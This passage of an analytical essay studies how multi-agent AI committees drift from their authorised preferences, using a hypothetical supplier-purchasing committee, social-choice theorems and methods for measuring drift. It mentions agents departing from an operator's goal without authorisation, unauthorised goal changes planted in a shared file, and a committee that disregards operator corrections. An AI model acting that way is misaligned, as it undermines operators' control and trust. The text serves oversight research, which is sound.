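When members can divide what the group consumes, the impatient member can be compensated for its declining weight. Both members can do better than under a fixed split if the impatient one takes more of its share early and the patient one takes more later. A committee that buys one set of parts for a whole factory can't divide them into individual shares, so the impatient agent loses influence without compensation. *Collective choice with heterogeneous time preferences* (Pakhnin, 2023), a survey of this literature, also treats private and common consumption as separate cases.

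Some evidence about real groups comes from human households. Millner and Heal cite household spending data from Adams and colleagues, who took their findings as a sign of inconsistency. The data clearly conflict with the idea that households are both time consistent and time invariant, but they fit reasonably well with consistent households whose members' weights shift over time. The couples' spending looks as if they meant to shift the weights, but data like these can't show whether they did.

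### Learning before or after the vote

When members learn something new, a group can update in two ways. The members can each revise their opinions and then vote again, or the group can revise its old verdicts directly. Dietrich and List (2022), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, call a group's procedure dynamically rational if both ways always lead to the same result.

The purchasing committee can show how the two come apart. Suppose C has nothing to sell, and the agents vote yes or no on three claims:

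- *Late*: A now delivers late three weeks in twenty.
- *Enough*: a record that bad would be reason enough to buy from B.
- *Buy B*: the next order should go to B.

As before, B is late one week in five, while A has until now been late only one week in twenty. Agent 1 goes by total cost and accepts *Enough*, because a batch from A would then cost €109 on average and a batch from B costs €108. Agent 2 wants B for its quality, regardless of A's record. Agent 3 cares about security of supply and rejects *Enough*, because A would still be late less often than B. Then the agents learn that *Late* is true.

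| | *Late* before | *Enough* before | *Buy B* before | *Late* after | *Enough* after | *Buy B* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent 3 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If the agents read the news and vote again, the order goes to B. Suppose instead that one agent keeps the committee's minutes and brings them up to date. The minutes reject all three claims. The agent changes *Late* to yes and has no reason to change anything else, because the committee has already said that such a record would not be reason enough. So the order goes to A. (The pattern of votes is Dietrich and List's, with the first two members swapped.)

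This makes preference drift harder to identify, because the same news leads the group to switch to B under one procedure but not the other. An observer needs to know how the group was supposed to take in the news before attributing a switch to drift. Showing all three agents the goal and the delivery record again, as suggested earlier, tests what happens when the members revise first.

Dietrich and List prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider voting rules that meet five conditions:

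- The rule gives a result for every combination of complete and consistent opinions.
- The result isn't the same whatever the members think.
- More support for a claim that the group already accepts never makes the group reject it.
- There is no fixed set of members such that the group accepts exactly what all of them accept. This excludes dictatorship and also a requirement of unanimity.
- The votes on a claim alone settle that claim, and the same standard applies to every claim.

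They also assume that anyone who learns something accepts it, changes nothing if they accepted it already, and keeps their opinions complete and consistent if they were so before. If the agenda contains three or more claims that contradict each other only when all are taken together, no rule that meets the five conditions is dynamically rational. In the example, the contradictory set is accepting *Late*, accepting *Enough* and rejecting *Buy B*. Most agendas with any logical connections between the claims contain such a set.

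The way out that Dietrich and List find most interesting is to drop the last condition. The committee votes only on certain claims, the premises, and works out the rest from them. Suppose it votes on *Late* and *Enough* and buys from B only if it accepts both. After the news, it accepts *Late* and still rejects *Enough*, so it orders from A. The minute-keeping agent follows the same method and also ends up with A. The result holds generally if the group adopts any verdict its members all share on a premise, if it also revises its opinions premise by premise, and if learning the same thing twice has no further effect.

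This causes two problems for the committee. Agent 2 wants B for its quality, but quality isn't on the list of premises, so it has no effect on the order. New information can also have no effect if it concerns a conclusion rather than a premise. An operator might tell the committee outright that B is the right supplier, and the committee could go on buying from A because neither premise had changed. This is a serious drawback for an AI system, since an operator's corrections will often take this form.

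### Pooling probabilities

Yes-or-no verdicts throw away a lot of information, so one might hope that the difficulty disappears when members report probabilities. It does, but only for the right method of pooling. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Geometric pooling multiplies them together, each raised to the power of the member's weight, and rescales the result so that the probabilities of all possible states add up to one:

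$$\text{linear: } p(s)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(s) \qquad\quad \text{geometric: } p(s)\propto\prod_i p_i(s)^{w_i}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

When someone learns a fact, Bayesian updating sets the probability of every state the fact excludes to zero and scales up the rest by the same factor, so the ratio between the probabilities of any two remaining states doesn't change. Under geometric pooling, the group's ratio between two states depends only on the members' ratios between those two states. The result is therefore the same whether the members update before pooling or the group updates afterwards.

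Under linear pooling, the group's ratio also depends on the total probability each member gave to the surviving states. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) illustrates this with two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel, each of whom thinks he would probably win.

| Probability that | Gentleman 1 | Gentleman 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 is stronger and would win | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Gentleman 2 is stronger and would win | 0.05 | 0.15 |
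| Gentleman 2 has a better weapon and would win | 0.10 | 0.70 |

They then learn that gentleman 2 doesn't have a better weapon. The chance that gentleman 1 would win is 83% if they average their probabilities and then update, but 72% if they update and then average. If they also average their utilities, a duel is worthwhile for the pair only if this chance is above 80%, so whether they fight depends on the order of the two steps. With geometric pooling, the chance is just over 80% in either order.

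The two linear results differ because gentleman 1 had given the surviving states a probability of 0.9 and gentleman 2 only 0.3. If they pool first, gentleman 1 contributes three-quarters of the surviving probability, so his opinion has more weight after the update. If they update first, their opinions have equal weight, and the result doesn't reflect who predicted the news better.

Dietrich proves that, when there are at least three possible states, a group can update its preferences rationally only if it pools probabilities geometrically and utilities linearly. He assumes that the group's preferences vary continuously with its members' preferences and respect their agreement at least when they all have the same beliefs. Pooling probabilities linearly fails even if the group can recalculate the weights from its members' current attitudes, unless one member gets all the weight. A group could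 make linear pooling work by remembering past forecasts and moving weight to the members who had expected the news. The weights would then depend on information about the past that the members' current attitudes don't contain, much as in Millner and Heal's scheme.

Geometric pooling also has weaknesses in a committee of AI agents. If any member with positive weight gives a state zero probability, the group does too, so one overconfident agent can rule out a possibility for everyone. Dietrich's condition also covers only information that all members receive, whereas agents often have different contexts. If two agents have equal weight and only one has read a report that doubles the odds it gives to a late delivery, the pooled odds rise by a factor of only about 1.4.

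### Verdicts that bind later verdicts

A group can also contradict itself even when it learns nothing new. Suppose the purchasing committee votes on three more claims: demand will grow next year (*Growth*), if demand grows, the factory needs a second supplier (*Need*), and the factory needs a second supplier (*Second*).

| | *Growth* | *Need* | *Second* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
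| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even if each agent is consistent, majority voting can lead the group to accept two premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and legal scholars had noticed it earlier in courts with several judges.

A committee that takes up one claim a week can avoid the contradiction by treating its earlier verdicts as binding, much as a court follows precedent. It votes freely as long as its earlier verdicts leave the next claim open. Once they settle a claim, it accepts what follows, whatever a new vote would say. List has studied procedures of this kind, whose results can depend on the order in which the claims come up. This is a form of path dependence, and here it produces three different records from the same opinions:

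| Order of votes | Free verdicts | Verdict forced by the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| *Growth*, *Need*, *Second* | Yes, yes | Accept *Second* |
| *Second*, *Growth*, *Need* | No, yes | Reject *Need* |
| *Second*, *Need*, *Growth* | No, yes | Reject *Growth* |

Two copies of the committee, with the same models, goal and information, could therefore follow opposite policies for months because they considered the claims in a different order. Whoever sets the order has considerable power over the outcome. The forced verdict may also affect other decisions. In the last row, the minutes record that demand will not grow, although two of the three agents expect it to, and that record would bind the committee when it decided whether to rent warehouse space.

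Precedent can even cause preference drift. Suppose the committee has always voted directly on whether to take on a second supplier and has always said no. In week 8 the operator asks it for a demand forecast and a general purchasing policy, so it votes on *Growth* and *Need*. If it treats the results as binding in week 9, it starts buying from a second supplier and keeps doing so. The only change is that the shared memory now records the committee's decisions on *Growth* and *Need*. No agent has changed its mind, nobody has learned anything about demand, and the operator hasn't authorised a new goal.

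A premise-based rule would prevent this by fixing in advance which claims the committee votes on. The committee would then take on a second supplier from the start, against the wishes of two members. That is better if the operator cares more about the committee's reasons than about how many agents support each order.

### When members or rules change

None of these theorems requires the members to be human. A program that averages its agents' scores for dated rewards is the kind of group Jackson and Yariv describe, and a program that averages probabilities has the problem Dietrich describes. However, the theorems assume that each member's attitudes are orderly. An agent whose votes vary between runs, or with the order of the options, doesn't meet this assumption, and there is no reason to expect a group of such agents to be more consistent than the theorems allow.

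The inconsistencies also arise only if the members differ. If they all have the same discount factor, the group can average their utilities and stay consistent. Dietrich and List likewise show that majority voting handles new information without trouble when more than half of the members hold exactly the same opinions. Three instances of one model with the same instructions and context may come close to this, but the second and third add little. The purchasing committee divides its roles so that somebody will object when the others overlook something, and an operator who wants that benefit has to accept some risk of reversals.

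The theorems also assume that the members stay the same, which is often untrue of AI committees. In the example of the patient and impatient agents, the operator might replace the impatient agent's model with one whose discount factor is 0.8. At equal weights, the group then values the 13 at 11.05 when the 10 becomes available, so it happens to wait as planned and the inconsistency disappears. Under Millner and Heal's weights, which protected the original group's plan, a replacement can instead create an inconsistency. By step five, the patient agent's seat carries 95% of the weight, so the plan depends almost entirely on which model occupies that seat. If a model with a factor of 0.7 takes it, the group values the 13 at about 9.0 and takes the 10.

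The other assumption that may fail is that the rule stays fixed, although in the discounting example a fixed rule causes the trouble. With equal weights at every step, the group breaks its plan. It keeps the plan only if the weights change at every step, so an observer could mistake one agent's shrinking influence for a fault. The current weights also have to be saved from one episode to the next, usually in shared memory. If an agent tidying the files at step five resets the weights to one half each, the group takes the 10, even though its members and written goal have not changed.

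## How can preference drift be measured?

An agent may switch from choosing A to choosing B because of chance, new information, a new goal, a change in the weight it gives an existing goal, or the loss of a sentence from its context. To detect drift, a researcher has to collect enough choices to rule out chance, then compare them in a way that separates the other causes.

### Counting choices

Suppose an operator repeatedly asks the committee to choose between A and B, first early in its life and again much later, with the same prices and delivery record each time. The committee chooses A in 70% of the early trials and 55% of the late ones. With $n$ trials in each period, the usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

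$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{p_1+p_2}{2}$$

With 100 independent trials in each period, $z$ is about 2.2, and an unchanged committee would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. With 20 trials in each period (14 choices of A, then 11), $z$ is about 1.0, and chance alone would produce such a gap about a third of the time.

Even the larger sample doesn't show that the committee now prefers B. The committee still chose A in 55% of the 100 late trials, so ranking A above B still predicts its choices best, though less reliably than before. But that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 65%, so the committee may already be more likely to choose B than A.

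The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but trials that share a memory are correlated. If an agent writes "B is the cheapest" in the supplier file, every later trial includes that line, and 100 late trials may record the effect of one event 100 times. If the trials come in runs of $m$ and any two trials from the same run have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ trials carry about as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With five runs observed early, five others observed late, 20 trials in each run and a correlation of 0.2, the 100 trials in each period are equivalent to about 21 independent trials, and $z$ falls back to 1.0.

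The right unit of analysis is therefore the whole run, meaning one committee started from scratch with its own memory. Following the same runs throughout gives an early rate, a late rate and a difference for each run. These differences also reveal patterns that an average hides. Suppose ten runs, with ten trials each per period, all choose A 70% of the time at first. The late average is 55% if every run drops by about 15 points, but also if seven runs stay the same and three fall to 20%. The second pattern suggests an accident in three committees, such as a lost sentence. A paired t-test on the ten differences in this second pattern gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is weaker evidence than the pooled trials seemed to provide.

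An operator with only one committee can still test whether that committee's preferences have changed. The operator saves the committee's full state in week 10 and again in week 20, starts 100 copies from each, and asks every copy the same question once. No copy sees another's answer, so the trials are independent given the saved state. The comparison doesn't show how often other committees would change in the same way.

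### Asking the same question again

Test-retest agreement is the share of questions that get the same answer on two occasions. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) measured it for eight models individually. Each prompt named two values, such as security and tradition, and specified a profession, a level of severity and a deadline. The model wrote a matching dilemma and then chose one of the values. Lee set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. When Lee repeated a prompt, the models made the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. When a model wrote five different dilemmas for the same conditions, all five choices agreed in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases.

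Lee concludes that wording causes most of the instability and randomness causes very little. The two sets of figures exaggerate the contrast, because five answers are less likely to all agree than two are. If the five answers split four to one, six of the ten possible pairs agree, and if they split three to two, four pairs agree. Two answers to different dilemmas must therefore agree between 74% and 88% of the time, which is still below the retest figures, so the conclusion holds. Lee also reports that at least three of the five answers agreed in every case, but this is true of any five answers to a two-way choice. The stated retest gap of three to four weeks fits poorly with the paper's dates, since the study ended on 10 April and two of the models entered it on 9 and 10 April.

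A test for drift has to question the running system with its memory in place, because a single model with an empty context and a temperature of zero may keep giving the same answers whatever happens to the committee it belongs to. The test also needs a baseline, because answers can vary without drift. For example, an agent that votes for A with a fixed probability of 0.8 and otherwise for B will agree with itself on only 68% of pairs of votes. Agreement of 50% between week 10 and week 20 would then be evidence of drift, but 68% would not. If the committee's minutes contain its earlier answer, the agents may just repeat it, so it is better to question copies of the system and then discard them, which keeps the test answers out of the minutes.

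Retesting works best on questions where the options are closely matched. A committee of agents that no longer considers late deliveries will still choose a supplier that is both cheaper and more punctual, so a test made up of such easy choices would not detect the change.

### Fitting a ranking to each period

Another method is to offer every pair of options and estimate a score for each option. In the Bradley–Terry model, option $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and the chance that it beats option $j$ is

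$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

The researcher fits the scores separately for each period and compares the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. This can show that the ranking has shifted even if individual choices are noisy.

The correlation misses changes in the strength of preferences. In the example of A and B, A leads in both periods, so the correlation is 1, even though the gap between the scores falls from 0.85 to 0.20. The size of the correlation also depends on the number of options. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of three gives 0.5, while the same swap in a ranking of 50 leaves the correlation above 0.999. Nearly tied options will change places by chance, so the researcher should split the trials from one period in half and see how well the halves agree.

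Fitted scores can also describe a group badly. Every one of the purchasing committee's pairwise choices is predictable, but the choices form a cycle, so the best-fitting scores are all equal. A committee that didn't care which supplier it used would get the same scores.

A similar problem arises inside single models. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 jokes, 50 possible victims of a runaway car, 50 city populations and 50 atomic half-lives. They varied the wording and showed each pair in both orders. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and it usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this condition more than noise could explain, even when the researchers held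 the wording and order fixed. For example, one model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture, in which the model picks one of up to five rankings for each comparison and follows it, with some chance of choosing at random instead. To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, they left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for the half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for the jokes and the cities.

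The number of rankings ranged from one, for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, to nearly five, for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the same questions. The highest estimates are less certain because the method recovered up to four rankings well in simulated data but did worse with five. The rankings do not necessarily represent values. Some models needed several rankings for city populations, and one placed Denver near the top in two rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated errors across comparisons could produce similar patterns.

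An agent that switches among fixed rankings can appear to drift. Suppose it chooses A over B 90% of the time under one ranking and 40% of the time under another. If it uses the first ranking in six of ten early episodes, it chooses A 70% of the time. If it uses the first ranking in three of ten late episodes, the rate falls to 55%. This drop can happen without any change in the agent, because six uses in one set of ten episodes and three in another is quite ordinary when an agent picks a ranking at random with fixed odds.

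This explanation works only if the agent keeps the same ranking for a whole episode. That is plausible when earlier answers stay in the context, but Chawla and colleagues' model picks a new ranking for every comparison, which adds no more than ordinary sampling noise. A researcher can check whether choices within an episode are more alike than choices from different episodes. A researcher can also fit the same rankings to the early and late periods and let only their shares vary. If the late choices can't be fitted without a new ranking, switching among the old ones can't explain them. If the shares have moved in nearly every run and don't move back, the odds of using each ranking have changed, which can be drift even though neither ranking is new.

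Comparing only overall rankings can also miss drift. Chawla and colleagues' comparisons between models show that two models can have similar overall rankings while their component rankings disagree. In the same way, the committee's overall rankings from an early and a late period could match almost perfectly even though it had replaced one set of component rankings with another.

### Purchases that no single set of preferences explains

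Revealed-preference tests avoid fitting scores. They assume that a buyer who could have afforded one basket but bought another likes the one they bought at least as much. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles. If a chain of purchases reveals that basket $x$ is at least as good as basket $y$, the buyer must never choose $y$ when $x$ costs strictly less. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey, explains that economists rely on GARP because a set of purchases obeys it exactly when some increasing utility function could have produced all of them.

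Suppose the committee can divide a budget between A and B, and the prices per batch vary:

| Week | Price of A | Price of B | Order | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €100 | €80 | 8 from A, 2 from B | €960 |
| 8 | €80 | €100 | 11 from A, 1 from B | €980 |
| 25 | €80 | €100 | 2 from A, 8 from B | €960 |
| 28 | €100 | €80 | 1 from A, 11 from B | €980 |

The two early orders obey GARP, and so do the two late ones. But in weeks 5 and 25, the committee spent €960 on its order when it could have bought the other week's order for €840. No single utility function can explain both choices, whereas a preference for A in the early weeks and for B in the late weeks explains all four orders.

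This test needs no assumption about the shape of the committee's preferences, but it can miss large changes. If prices stay the same and only the budget varies, no pattern of orders can break the rule. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces one remedy to the economist Gary Becker, who considered consumers choosing at random from what they could afford. Passing a test is weak evidence of stable preferences if random orders would usually pass it too.

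GARP also doesn't use dates, so a committee that alternated between two rankings every week would fail as badly as one that changed once. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (2025) divides the pooled choices of many people into blocks that each pass the test, and one could divide a committee's history into periods in the same way. But any history passes if the periods are short enough, because a single order cannot conflict with itself. Choosing the dividing date in advance, such as the week of the compaction, and then checking whether random divisions of the same orders produce as many conflicts is safer. If the date is unknown, *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* (2016) offers a test for a point where a utility function changes by a linear amount, with a version for noisy data.

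A group can fail GARP without drifting, because its voting rule may produce cycles even within a single period. If each period's orders pass on their own but the pooled orders fail, that suggests drift. Consistency in test purchases may also be a poor guide to consistency in the committee's real orders. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) studied human shoppers and found no correlation between their consistency in experiments and in records of their actual purchases.

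### Asking in advance and again when the choice is due

The most direct test of a plan is to ask for a choice in advance and repeat the question when the time comes, as Halevy did with students. For example, the operator asks the committee in week 10 whether it will want a €500 rebate in week 30 or €520 in week 31, then asks again in week 30. If the committee reverses its choice without relevant news, its choices are time-inconsistent.

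A second question in week 30 helps to distinguish drift from a constant temptation to take immediate money. The operator asks about €500 in week 50 and €520 in week 51, which are as far away as the first pair of rebates was in week 10. The committee that was always tempted again plans to wait, but the committee that received an impatient model in week 20 now wants the €500, which shows that its preferences have changed. As with retesting, the operator should put the advance question to a copy of the committee, because a committee that finds its own promise in the minutes may keep it for that reason.

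*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) shows that such questions need careful design. Qwen3 models answered a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones, followed by a finer search for the point at which each model changed its answer. The models showed an extreme but inconsistent preference for early payment. The study also checks separately whether answers stay the same when the order, labels or framing change, and whether they make sense given the dates. Two models can both choose the later option 40% of the time, one because of the dates and the other because of where the option appears. These results are for single models, but a model whose answers depend on an option's position could reverse a plan in the rebate test just because the operator had listed the rebates in a different order.

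### How long a plan lasts

Survival analysis asks when a plan fails as well as whether it does. It starts from the hazard $h(t)$, the probability that the plan fails at step $t$ given that it has lasted until then. The probability that it survives beyond step $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(s)\bigr)$$

The method can also use runs that end early for reasons other than abandoning the plan. Suppose ten committees adopt a plan to buy from A. One abandons it in week 5, another stops in week 8 because its server fails, and a third abandons it in week 12. After week 5, the estimated survival rate is 9/10. Eight committees are still running in week 12, so the estimate becomes 9/10 × 7/8, or about 79%. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts the committee whose server failed for as long as it was running.

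The largest application to language-model agents adapts the marshmallow test, in which children could have one treat immediately or two if they waited. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) gave agents from eight model families up to 20 steps. At each step, an agent could claim one marshmallow, which ended its episode, or defer. An agent that deferred to the end received two. The study varied whether agents saw what their peers did, the age in their persona (child, adult, senior or none), how much the persona liked marshmallows (four levels), and whether a tool for questioning themselves was required or optional. That made 64 conditions for each model family and 84,540 trajectories in all.

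Agents claimed early in 14,025 trajectories. This is 16.6% of the total, although the paper gives 17.6%. About 6% of agents claimed at the very first step, after which the risk was low. The paper's median of 17 steps before a claim is an average across conditions, so it should not be read as the point at which a typical agent gave in. The average also hides different patterns among the models:

- GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low and nearly constant hazard.
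- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's claims were concentrated in the first few steps.
- Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a second rise in the last six steps.

The persona mattered most. At any given step, the odds of a claim were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child, and 5.6 times as high for one playing a senior, as for one playing an adult. When the researchers removed the personas, nearly all agents waited to the end. Making agents question themselves raised the odds of a claim by about 10%. Letting them see their peers made almost no difference on average.

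Bogdanov and colleagues also classified the reasons agents wrote down just before claiming. Impulse or craving accounted for 43% of the reasons in the first steps but only 16% in the last six. In those last six steps, the most common type of reason was weighing costs against benefits, and a fifth of the reasons mentioned fatigue. A language model doesn't get tired during the task, and the researchers think it more likely that the agents were reproducing how people write about waiting. Among agents that claimed, more elaborate reasoning was only slightly more self-contradictory, with a correlation of 0.04. This is weak support for the paper's claim that long reasoning is a poor sign of reliability, especially since the comparison leaves out every agent that waited.

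The study measures individual agents rather than the group, because each agent decided about its own marshmallow and no rule combined the decisions into a joint outcome. It is also debatable how many of the claims were changes of preference. About a third of them came at the first step, when the agent had no earlier plan to abandon. An agent playing a child who craves marshmallows may also have claimed one simply to stay in character. The late claims by Llama and Devstral are the best candidates for drift, because those agents had already deferred more than a dozen times.

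Agents that could see their peers were not independent either, since those that saw many peers claim were more likely to claim themselves. The near-zero average effect may therefore combine rooms where patience spread with rooms where impatience spread. For these conditions, the room should be the unit of analysis, because tests that treat every agent as a separate observation will overstate the certainty of the results.

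A version for groups would follow many committees and record the week in which each one abandoned its plan. One order from B shouldn't count as abandonment if the chair votes for B one week in five by chance. Requiring three in a row reduces the chance of a false alarm in any given three weeks to 0.8%. If the operator announces a new goal, observation of that committee ends there, as it did for the committee whose server failed. Survival analysis would then show whether the risk of abandonment peaks after compactions or rises steadily, but not what a committee prefers after the switch or whether it later returns to A.

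### Separating authorised changes from the rest

None of these methods can show on its own whether somebody authorised a change, and a single stability score would favour agents that ignore legitimate updates. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) therefore scores drift separately from revision in response to evidence, using 2,400 annotated multi-session conversations. It found that models that adapted strongly to the user were poor at resisting drift, while models that stuck to facts missed legitimate changes.

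*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an agent respects limits on who may change its identity. The benchmark installs a file that states an agent's name, origin, mission, values and working habits, and who may change them. It checks whether the agent accepts an authorised change, rejects an unauthorised one, keeps the authorised change in later conversations, and returns to the old identity after an authorised rollback. Zhao and Zhao tested 16 invented identities with 32 questions each on three GPT-5.6 configurations, for a total of 1,536 responses. Average scores for handling updates ranged from 52% to 89%, depending on the model and the set of identities.

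These scores don't show that the models checked anyone's authority. Every authorised change arrived in a system message, the channel developers use for instructions, and every unauthorised one came from the user. An agent that obeyed all system messages and ignored all user requests would pass without reading the rules in its file, as Zhao and Zhao acknowledge. A better test would include some valid changes sent through the user's channel with proper credentials and some invalid ones sent through the system channel. This matters for the purchasing committee, where an unauthorised change of goal is most likely to arrive as a line in the shared supplier file, which every agent normally trusts.

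Other results from the benchmark show how easily a researcher can mistake an omission for a change. The agents correctly named the identity that preceded them in their lineage in all 48 cases when asked directly, but mentioned it in only one of 48 when asked to describe themselves and where they came from in four sentences. In a follow-up with eight identities, seven gave their lineage when the request listed the details to include. Likewise, an agent that stops mentioning the cost of late deliveries may still take it into account, so the test should ask it to choose a supplier. The benchmark's overall scores also depend on the grader. Claude Opus 5 scored the same responses an average of 12.5 points lower than GPT-6 Astra did. The benchmark provides a way to classify changes, but it doesn't estimate how often groups accept unauthorised ones, because it covers single agents and took only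 one response per condition.

### The Agent Stability Index

The index that Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes is meant for whole multi-agent systems. It combines 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability:

| Group of measures | Weight | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, stability of reasoning steps, accuracy of stated confidence |
| Tools | 0.25 | Which tools agents call, in what order and with what settings |
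| Coordination | 0.25 | How often agents agree, how many messages a handover takes, whether agents keep to their roles |
| Boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs, new kinds of error, how often people have to intervene |

Rath calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and counts a system as drifting when its index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Rath reports that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and that drifting systems complete 51% of their tasks, compared with 87% for stable ones.

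All of these figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows. The simulation assigned agents the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, so the results follow from Rath's assumptions about how such agents change. They are not observations of deployed systems, although the paper's limitations section mentions "our data" from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months. Some comparisons are also partly circular. For instance, drifting systems needed more human intervention, but the intervention rate is one of the 12 measures used to identify them.

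None of the 12 measures records which option the group prefers, which is a more basic problem for measuring preference drift. After the purchasing committee loses the sentence about late deliveries, its agents still use the same tools, write reports of the same length and keep to their roles. With all three suppliers on offer, they used to split three ways, but now two of them vote for B, so the measure of agreement improves. Even if the similarity of outputs fell to zero, the index would lose only 0.10, because that measure has a third of a weight of 0.30. The index could therefore stay at 0.90 while the committee bought from the wrong supplier every week. It would also fall if a new model wrote shorter reports and called different tools but ordered the same parts.

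The index and measures of text may still be useful as alarms, since a sudden change in behaviour is a good reason to look at the choices. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) tracks the meaning of posts in a feed written by agents. It fixes the schedule and comparison conditions in advance, which is good practice for any study of drift. However, a committee's discussions can change a great deal while its orders stay the same. Goal-drift scores measure what agents do, but only in relation to an assigned goal.

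### Swapping one part at a time

An experiment can go further than these methods and find out which part of the system caused a change. Suppose a researcher runs 20 purchasing committees from the same starting point for 20 weeks, saves the complete state of each in week 10 and week 20, and keeps a log of all news and authorised changes. The researcher can then combine parts of the two saved states, while holding the voting rule, the operator's goal and the current delivery record fixed:

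| Version | Shared memory | Members | Roles | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early committee | Week 10 | Week 10 | Week 10 | Week 10 |
| Late committee | Week 20 | Week 20 | Week 20 | Week 20 |
| Memory swapped | **Week 10** | Week 20 | Week 20 | Week 20 |
| Members swapped | Week 20 | **Week 10** | Week 20 | Week 20 |
| Roles swapped | Week 20 | Week 20 | **Week 10** | Week 20 |
| Contexts swapped | Week 20 | Week 20 | Week 20 | **Week 10** |

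Fresh copies of each version face the same choices, with the suppliers listed in different orders. If the later committee prefers supplier B but returns to supplier A with its old memory restored, the current memory was maintaining the new preference.

Swapping one component at a time can miss a cause that is present in two of them. Suppose the early committee chooses A over B in 90% of trials and the late one in 20%. Restoring the old memory raises the rate only to 30%, because agent 1's summary still lacks the sentence about late deliveries. Restoring the old contexts raises it only to 35%, because agent 1 treats the line "B is the cheapest" in the supplier file as settled. Restoring both raises it to 88%. A researcher who tried only single swaps would conclude that neither mattered much. To avoid this mistake, the researcher can test all 16 combinations, or also swap in the opposite direction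 by putting the week 20 memory into the early committee. If the early committee then switches to B, the memory alone is enough to cause the change.

The design also needs baselines to show whether interaction between agents had any effect. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) ran agents with assigned opinions both with and without discussion, and attributed the difference in drift to social influence. Since the amount of drift depended on the underlying model, both conditions have to use the same one. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) compared the results of deliberation with those of a simple averaging rule, and measured agreement separately from whether agents kept the priorities of their roles.

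For the purchasing committee, each agent would first vote alone, with its own role, context and access to the shared memory, and a program would apply the committee's voting rule to the three votes. If the result is B, the drift doesn't depend on discussion. If the result is A but the committee orders from B after talking, something in the discussion caused the change. A single agent with the operator's goal and the same memory would serve as a further comparison. If it also switches to B, the cause would affect any system that read those records, whether or not it was a group.

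Some swaps produce situations that would never occur in practice. If agent 1's history shows it chairing 20 meetings and its instructions now name agent 2 as chair, the contradiction may affect the vote. The researcher can edit the history to match, but that changes the context too. Every study should also include a sham swap, which saves and reloads the late committee without changing anything, in case restarting the agents alone changes their choices.

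The score for each swap is the change in the committee's choices within each run, averaged over runs. The number of runs therefore matters more than the number of questions. In a two-sided sign test, which counts only the direction of each change, if all runs change in the same direction, the p-value is 0.06 with five runs and 0.03 with six, however many choices each committee makes.

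## How does accumulated context change choices?

A language model's weights stay the same while it works, so the same text always gives it the same odds of choosing supplier A. But an agent on the purchasing committee rarely reads the same text twice. By week 20, its context also contains its own earlier votes, the other agents' arguments and documents it opened for other tasks. Any of these can change its next vote, even if compaction has removed nothing.

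### Earlier answers as examples

Developers often put worked examples in a prompt because language models are good at continuing a pattern. An agent's own earlier replies can have the same effect, even when no one intends it. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured attention, which is how heavily a model draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes the next one. As the context grew, attention to the model's own earlier replies rose steadily, while attention to its standing instructions fell. The tenth token of a new reply drew especially on tokens near the tenth position in earlier replies. This looks like copying, though attention alone can't prove that copying caused a particular action.

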